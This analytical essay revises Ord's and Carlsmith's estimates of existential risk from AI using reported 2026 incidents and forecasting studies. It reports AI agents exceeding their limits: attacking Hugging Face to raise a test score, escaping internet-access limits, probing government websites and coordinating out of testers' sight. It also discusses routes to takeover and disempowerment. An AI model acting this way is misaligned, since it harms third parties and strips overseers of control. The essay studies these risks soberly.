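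In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish specification gaming, where a system finds an unexpected way to satisfy an objective while violating its intention, from a treacherous turn, where a system behaves well in training but shows different priorities once deployed. The Hugging Face attack looks like specification gaming. Grey and Segerie also define deception narrowly, as a mismatch between what a model internally represents and what it tells people. Surprise among OpenAI's staff does not meet that definition.

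Agents that run on the same models in the same test are likely to fail in the same way, so 700 of them are closer to one piece of evidence than to 700. The incidents at Anthropic are more independent, but its tests and training methods probably resemble OpenAI's. Estimating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tests ended without an incident.

A rough calculation shows how all this could change Carlsmith's estimate. He gave 40% to the premise that well-behaved systems are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones. Suppose that incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if he was right about that, and still had a 45% chance if he was wrong, because new software often misbehaves in tests. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises his 40% to 57% and his total from 5.1% to 7.3%. A ratio of 5 would raise the premise to 77% and the total to 9.9%.

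The ratio of 2 seems more defensible, because both innocent explanations are plausible and they make the incidents fairly likely even if alignment turns out to be manageable. Incidents in which agents broke out of properly configured tests, or broke out with no score to gain, would justify a higher ratio.

### Whether people correct failures in time

Ord and Carlsmith both expect people to react to warning signs. If correction works, we would expect developers to notice failures quickly, make them public, stop the work concerned and prevent a repeat. Evidence against it would be developers noticing failures late, carrying on because their rivals do, and having the same trouble again. The record of 2026 includes examples of both.

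The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July covered tests that had begun in April, so some of its breaches may have gone unreported for months.

Both companies then stopped some of their work:

- In August OpenAI paused the part of its training that prepares new models for release for two weeks, as Axios reported, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
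- Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- In late September OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools.
- OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, as Reuters reported from the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that OpenAI had authorised.

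These decisions delayed the companies and probably cost them money, and they would be surprising if competition made it impossible to stop. The shelved release bears on two steps. OpenAI had built a model worth releasing before it could make the model stay within bounds, as we would expect if Carlsmith's premise about alignment is true. But OpenAI held the model back, and his next premise, that deployed systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage, requires companies to deploy such systems anyway.

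The September pause also shows that the August one hadn't solved the problem. Press Trust of India traced the September pause to a training run on 20 September, in which an agent got past limits on its internet access. That was 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. On either account, OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their limits more than once in a few months.

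Competition also makes correction less likely. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to it. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the first on its own. It would have less need to ask for the other two if it felt free to slow down by itself.

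Grey and Segerie list competitive pressure among the conditions that make every AI risk more likely and more severe, alongside accidents, corporate indifference and coordination failures. They reproduce an index from summer 2025 that graded seven AI companies on their plans for controlling systems at least as capable as humans, and none scored above a D. The grades cover published strategies and research, so they are weak evidence of how a company would behave in an emergency, but they count against the idea that the industry was ready.

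The number of developers matters because one careless company may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose six companies could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 90% chance of stopping in time. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six stop is 53%. The pauses of 2026 are good evidence about two companies that were under intense public attention at the time.

The pauses so far are also evidence about easy cases. Sienicki and Sienicki compare what AI systems can do with what people can do to understand, limit and interrupt them. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens. They stress that neither has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may still be more than sufficient. In 2026 they were, since OpenAI could stop a training run by deciding to. Carlsmith is worried about systems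 that could prevent that, and no pause so far has tested such a system.

This evidence should hardly lower Ord's estimate, since his figures already assume that near misses will prompt a response. Carlsmith also allowed for correction when he gave 65% to the trillion-dollar step, but the companies stopped sooner, and at a much lower level of harm, than a pessimist would have predicted. Lowering his 65% to 50% seems fair, so his original total would fall from 5.1% to 4.0%.

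### From a failure to a permanent worldwide loss

The last step, from a serious failure to a permanent loss, is the largest, and nobody has seen anything like it. People can only study whether there are routes from one to the other and what stands in the way. Careful study should find at least one route without a firm physical barrier if the step is possible, and a barrier on every route if it is not.

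RAND's 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is the most direct attempt to find out whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer's team found no route to extinction through nuclear war, but found possible routes through engineered disease and powerful greenhouse gases. Quotations in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) show how tentative the last two findings are.

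The team could not decide whether disease was a likely threat. It called deliberate heating of the planet a "true extinction threat", but found it unclear how AI would play a key part in it. It also warned that several methods could succeed together even if each would fail alone, and that survivors of a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster.

RAND tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single convincing scenario would refute it, and the gases come close to doing that. But a scenario that can't be ruled out could have a probability of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000, and RAND didn't estimate the probability.

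The four conditions that Vermeer's team set for extinction by AI are more useful, because we can check how close present systems are to meeting them.

| Condition for extinction by AI | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| It aims to cause extinction | None. METR's explanation for the Hugging Face attack is about a test score |
| It controls the key physical systems | Agents have broken into computer networks, which is well short of running factories or weapons |
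| It persuades people to help and avoids detection | Partial. Vermeer notes that developers have seen a capacity for scheming and deception, and hundreds of agents coordinated without the testers' knowledge |
| It keeps working without human maintainers | None. RAND expects that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down |

There is no evidence for two of the four conditions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites a similar judgement from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, that today's systems cannot cause a loss of control. Both judgements are about present systems, while Ord and Carlsmith estimate what future ones will do. The judgements imply that a catastrophe in 2026 is very unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about 2060.

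### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

RAND's conditions are for extinction, which is exceptionally hard to bring about. A catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins add that people's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would also have to be inadequate.

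Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose control of their future but may stay numerous and prosperous. Evidence for one outcome isn't evidence for the others, and a claim that a loss is permanent needs its own support. A century without recovery would not prove that a loss is permanent, because recovery might still be possible in the next.

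Collapse probably adds the least to the risk. Grey and Segerie note that people recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and according to research they cite, permanent collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. So if most AI catastrophes would not kill everyone, most of the ones with survivors would have to involve disempowerment.

It could happen suddenly, through a system that takes control, or slowly, as people and institutions hand over one decision after another because AI can make those decisions better or faster. Each transfer may be sensible, but together they could weaken the institutions through which people object or change course. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone proves nothing, since people often delegate and keep the power to reverse it. The pauses of 2026 are modest evidence that people still have that power over AI.

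Their arithmetic shows why the slow version matters. Let *c* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and *q* the chance that humanity then avoids all three permanent outcomes. Let *g* be the chance of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe. The total is

*c*(1 − *q*) + *g*.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so these are only illustrative. If *c* is 10%, *q* is 80% and *g* is 3%, the total is 2% plus 3%, or 5%. If RAND's findings on human resilience persuade someone to raise *q* to 95%, the first part falls to 0.5%, but the total is still 3.5% because evidence that people are hard to kill doesn't change *g*.

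Disempowerment would also make RAND's condition about human maintainers easier to meet. An AI that controlled people without killing them could have them run the power stations for as long as it needed them. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that such an AI could then take its time. This assumes that its control would last, which is the hardest part to show. Human tyrannies have ended when rulers died, armies changed sides or outsiders intervened. A system that can copy itself doesn't die of old age, but it might still break down, face rivals or undergo a change in its goals.

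No experiment or incident has tested any of this. The case for permanent loss and most of the case against it rest on argument.

### Direct evidence and argument in Carlsmith's chain

The table below shows Carlsmith's six premises with the changes suggested so far. The revised figures are illustrations, and another reader could defend different ones.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Revised | Basis for the premise now |
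|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced planning systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | Direct evidence of progress, plus forecasts |
| Strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 95% | Direct: companies are already building and selling agents |
| Well-behaved systems are much harder to build than attractive, dangerous ones | 40% | 57% | Some direct evidence, with innocent readings |
| Deployed systems do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | Small incidents and pauses, and argument for anything larger |
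| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 40% | Argument alone |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | Argument alone, and partly a judgement of value |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **8.2%** | |

The total rises by a factor of 1.6. Most of the increase comes from the first two premises, which have the best evidence. If the alignment premise were unchanged, the product would be 5.8%.

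The revised figures keep Carlsmith's 40% for permanent loss only because nothing has happened to change it. It was a judgement in 2021 and still is. If it were 4%, the total would be 0.8%. For this premise alone to bring the total down to Ord's estimate of natural risk, 1 in 10,000, it would have to be about 1 in 2,000. That would mean near certainty that people could recover from a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI.

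Some future observations could change the 40% estimate a lot. It should rise if a system keeps running after its developers have seriously tried to shut it down, or if agents keep themselves supplied with money and computers for months without help. It should fall if developers repeatedly regain control of capable systems that are resisting them, in tests designed to make that difficult.

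## How to compare the estimate with other forecasts

Ord and Carlsmith read much of the same literature, and the largest step in their argument, from a serious failure to a permanent loss, still rests on judgement, so it is useful to compare their judgement with other people's. Several groups have estimated the risk of extinction or catastrophe from AI, and their median answers run from 1 in 30 million to more than 1 in 2. Part of that range is real disagreement, and the rest comes from differences in the outcome, the deadline and the way researchers asked the question. Each figure therefore needs those details beside it.

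### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on existential risk in general or on a particular danger such as AI or nuclear war. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts over four stages. The institute paid for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

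Rewards for accurate forecasts about 2100 would come too late to matter, so for distant dates the institute used reciprocal scoring, which pays participants for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors and a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
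|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The AI figures cover only extinction, so they are best compared with the extinction portion of Ord's estimate, which would be 5% if half of his catastrophes end in extinction and 1% if a tenth do. The AI experts' 3% is between these two illustrative figures, and the superforecasters' estimate is below both.

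Even so, the superforecasters put the extinction risk from AI far above the natural risk. They gave nuclear war a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI, and gave natural causes a chance roughly ten times lower than nuclear war. That makes their AI risk about 50 times their own estimate of natural risk and 38 times Ord's. Anyone who cites them against Ord therefore still accepts that AI risk is more than 30 times the natural risk. They disagree with him more about engineered disease, to which they gave a 0.01% chance of causing extinction and he gave a 1 in 30 chance of causing existential catastrophe.

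Both groups were unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out far more often (51% compared with 19%), and one commenter on the announcement suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The briefing for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%, which may have moved some answers closer to 5%.

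Reciprocal scores measure how well someone predicts other people's forecasts. People with high scores tended to give lower risks, but this may not show that the superforecasters' low figures are more accurate. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

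Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. They would find this puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for support for what they already think, especially when nobody will prove them wrong for decades. The second explanation fits the finding that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

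### How much of the gap is about arrival

The superforecasters may have given low numbers only because they doubted that very capable AI would come. The institute's survey after the tournament can be used to check this, because it asked for the chance of human extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can do all human work) exists by 2070.

| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
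|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if such AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if such AI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the tournament's results because it covers only the 78 superforecasters and about two dozen AI experts who answered. Assuming arrival multiplies the superforecasters' figure by a little over four and the experts' by three. This shrinks the gap between the groups from ninefold to sixfold, so most of their disagreement is about what happens after arrival. Ord's figure assuming arrival is 20%, but it is for the broader outcome.

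Their reasons are mostly about how hard it would be to kill everyone. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps 10,000 people belong to groups with no contact with the outside world. An AI fighting for control would have no more reason to hunt them down than to exterminate raccoons. This is a good argument against extinction, similar to RAND's, but a weak one against permanent disempowerment, which the tournament didn't cover.

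### The adversarial collaboration

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned group.

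This time the outcome was existential catastrophe, defined narrowly as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. That definition excludes a future in which an AI rules eight billion comfortable people forever. Ord would count such a future as an existential catastrophe, so both groups' estimates leave out part of what his 1 in 10 includes.

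The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The debate had little to do with even that small movement, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed. People in projects of this type also often keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars questioned reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

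| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has at least one of several severe effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The first row rules out the simplest explanation, that the groups disagree about whether very capable AI will arrive this century. Both expect it to, so dividing each group's risk estimate by its probability of arrival barely changes the estimate. The results are 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, the latter being close to Ord's 20%.

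The groups differ much more on the third row. Sceptics argued that a long tail of tasks would still need people, and that an AI would need strong physical as well as mental abilities to do severe damage. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The severe effects in the last row include extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. This category is broader than the one in the second row, so the two can't be compared directly. Still, a 30% risk spread evenly over a thousand years is about 3.5% a century, and the sceptics spread theirs fairly evenly. Many of them found even their low figures worrying, and one said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

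### A disagreement of two hundred to one

In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 0.12% is about 1 to 830. Moving from the sceptics' estimate to the concerned group's would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, would supply slightly more than that. At the start of the project the ratio was about 333, so eight weeks of work reduced it by a factor of 1.6.

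People's estimates can differ by a factor of 200 because they started from different estimates or because they read the evidence differently. If both groups had started at 1 in 100, the concerned group would have needed arguments 25 times more probable if AI is dangerous than if it is safe, and the sceptics would have needed evidence 8 times more probable if it is safe. The difficulty of killing everyone might provide some of that evidence, but the sceptics mostly found the arguments for danger unpersuasive, and unpersuasive arguments should leave an estimate roughly unchanged.

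Different starting points seem a better explanation for most of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species reached their continents. Each side had picked a reference class before it looked at AI. For a risk with no track record, starting points from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 seemed defensible. If the sceptics began at the low end and the concerned group at the high end, that would explain a factor of about 53 in the odds, and different readings of the arguments would explain the remaining factor of 4.

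The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because the groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics generally didn't, but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems.

One reader of the institute's summary thought that an argument is probably bad if it doesn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records. He also thought that worried people have a motive to believe the argument, because being right would make them some of the most important people in history. His warning about motives is fair, but the sceptics' rejection is strong evidence against the argument only if they would have accepted a sound version, and people who distrust long theoretical arguments might well have rejected that too. Another reader pointed out that predicting a break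 with history takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same, because the forecaster has to explain why the break will happen.

### What would change their minds

The participants looked for cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change the estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. For the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce the expected disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

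Such a small effect is less surprising than it looks, because if people agreed on the probable answer to a question, and that answer would bring their views closer, their views would already be closer. The groups' other main uncertainties also differed. The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from seeing an AI seek power harmfully.

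Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative crux. A sceptic who starts at 1% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. The rise implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, but settling the dispute would take a ratio of 208.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is relevant to this question but doesn't answer it, because an agent that can break into a network may not be able to survive its developers' efforts to turn it off.

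### Which group forecasts better

If one side had been more accurate on questions with known answers, that might be a reason to trust its forecasts for 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had almost identical scores. The gap between the best and worst groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

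The experts did better on AI, although both groups underestimated progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
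| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Each of the four results was two to four times more probable under the experts' forecasts. The results aren't independent, because the same general improvement in AI systems lay behind all of them, so the combined ratio is probably closer to that of a single result. If they were independent, the four ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence in the experts' favour.

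Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than forecast. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. So the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only in the field where change was fast.

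The superforecasters' mistake about the speed of AI progress is still a reason to raise their estimate of the risk. When they assumed that very capable AI would exist by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose to 1%. This suggests that correcting only that mistake would raise their estimate to about 1%, which would not explain the rest of the gap between their estimate and Ord's.

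The institute found no significant correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about any long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants and the least accurate quarter did not consistently differ in their views of this century's risks. This counts against the argument, often made by sceptics, that better forecasters worry less, but it doesn't support higher estimates of risk either.

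A test of this sort could have settled little. A simple rule that predicts no change did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many of the questions were about improbable events that didn't happen. The same rule would give every catastrophe a probability of zero, and its record would be excellent until a catastrophe happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

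A commenter on the tournament's results noted that Metaculus and a forecasting team called Samotsvety, which had both done well in a yearly contest, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed this because he agreed with their estimates.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. In one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

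### Panels and surveys

The tournament's forecasts date from before ChatGPT. The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Panel members answered separately for a world in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

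| Catastrophe from AI by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The last figure equals Ord's, but it is the probability of a different event. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. Forecasters in the tournament judged extinction from any cause to be between a ninth and a third as probable as catastrophe. Applying the same proportions to the panel's 10% gives a 1% to 3% chance of extinction. The panel's question also excludes a takeover in which few people die, which Ord includes, so his answer to that question could be higher or lower than the panel's.

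The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The $100 billion threshold is a tenth of the one in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Superforecasters are therefore at least as worried as experts about large accidents. Their doubts in the earlier studies were about whether such accidents would lead to the end of humanity.

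AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers had a much bigger sample and took far less of each person's time. It used several versions of the question. In one, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. This wording comes closest to Ord's definition, but it has no deadline, so a respondent could be thinking of the year 2500.

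The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. A person who thinks all respondents are equally likely to be right should use the mean, by the same reasoning as averaging over priors, which gave about 1 in 200. The median is less affected by careless answers. Neither is much evidence of how carefully the typical respondent had thought.

| Study | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
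|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | Sceptics | Extinction or million-year collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | Concerned participants | Extinction or million-year collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
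| Expert panel, 2026 | Experts, slow progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Experts, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |

No two of these studies used both the same outcome and the same deadline. The collaboration's medians also don't measure how common each view is, because the organisers picked the participants for their views.

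### Percentages and odds

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed the public. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number, the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median answer in odds was 1 in 30 million.

The odds version came with three examples: a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). These may have pulled answers down. The format may also matter. People usually see percentages used for things that might well happen, such as an election result, and odds used for lotteries, so a respondent who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" could write 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other. One commenter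 proposed separating the two effects by giving very rare examples, such as death by lightning, with the percentage question and ordinary ones, such as the roll of a die, with the odds question.

A Forecasting Research Institute employee, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably weaker in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much weaker it was. An effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still have been a factor of 750, which is larger than the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group.

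Ord's thousandfold gap can't come from a difference in format, because he wrote all his estimates as odds, from 1 in a billion for a stellar explosion to 1 in 10 for AI. The public's answers give us reason to distrust comparisons between a natural risk that one person calculated as odds and an AI risk that another quickly estimated as a percentage.

Even the verb in a question can affect the forecast. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die on which one side certainly has a star and three more might have one. Someone could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, but might answer 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. Both answers are based on the same knowledge of the die. CSET suggests reporting both numbers, which specialists call belief and plausibility. For AI catastrophe, the first might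 be very small and the second quite large, and a survey that forces people to give one number can't show which of the two they had in mind.

### Agreement that adds nothing

The median estimate at the 2008 Oxford conference was 5%, though that figure is now only of historical interest. Carlsmith also reached 5% in 2021, as did the median AI researcher in 2023. This agreement would be some evidence for the figure if the three estimates were independent, but Carlsmith had read Ord, and people who take part in surveys have often seen the results of earlier ones.

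Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. For the human researchers who answered the same question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

Kauk concludes that the 241 answers agreeing with Ord are unlikely to be independent judgements. Models learn from text that includes published estimates of AI risk, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If advanced AI were harmless, the same estimates would still be in the training data and the models would presumably still answer about 10%. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and asking more models doesn't increase it.

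Two of Kauk's results are harder to dismiss as repetition of published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures: a typical model gave 7.0% at the cheap end and 13.2% at the expensive end. Models that reasoned for longer gave nearly the same estimate but a higher upper limit. The expensive models may estimate the danger more accurately, or they may reproduce more of what worried people have written. It could help to train models on text without the published estimates, as Kauk suggests, and see whether their answers change.

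A very high figure can be just as uninformative. In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. About 180 people attended, and because they had chosen to go to a talk about this book, their estimates may not represent those of the general public.

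The survey adapted the AI Impacts question but added the assumption that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which makes a bad outcome more likely. It also replaced free answers with seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Kestin and Soares converted each range to its midpoint, so a person who thought the risk was 1 in 10,000 counted as 2.5%. The seven midpoints average 50%, so an audience ticking boxes at random would have averaged almost the same as this one did before the talk.

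The audience probably didn't answer at random, since 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The change in their estimates after the talk is more informative than the estimates themselves, although it measures persuasion and not risk. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.
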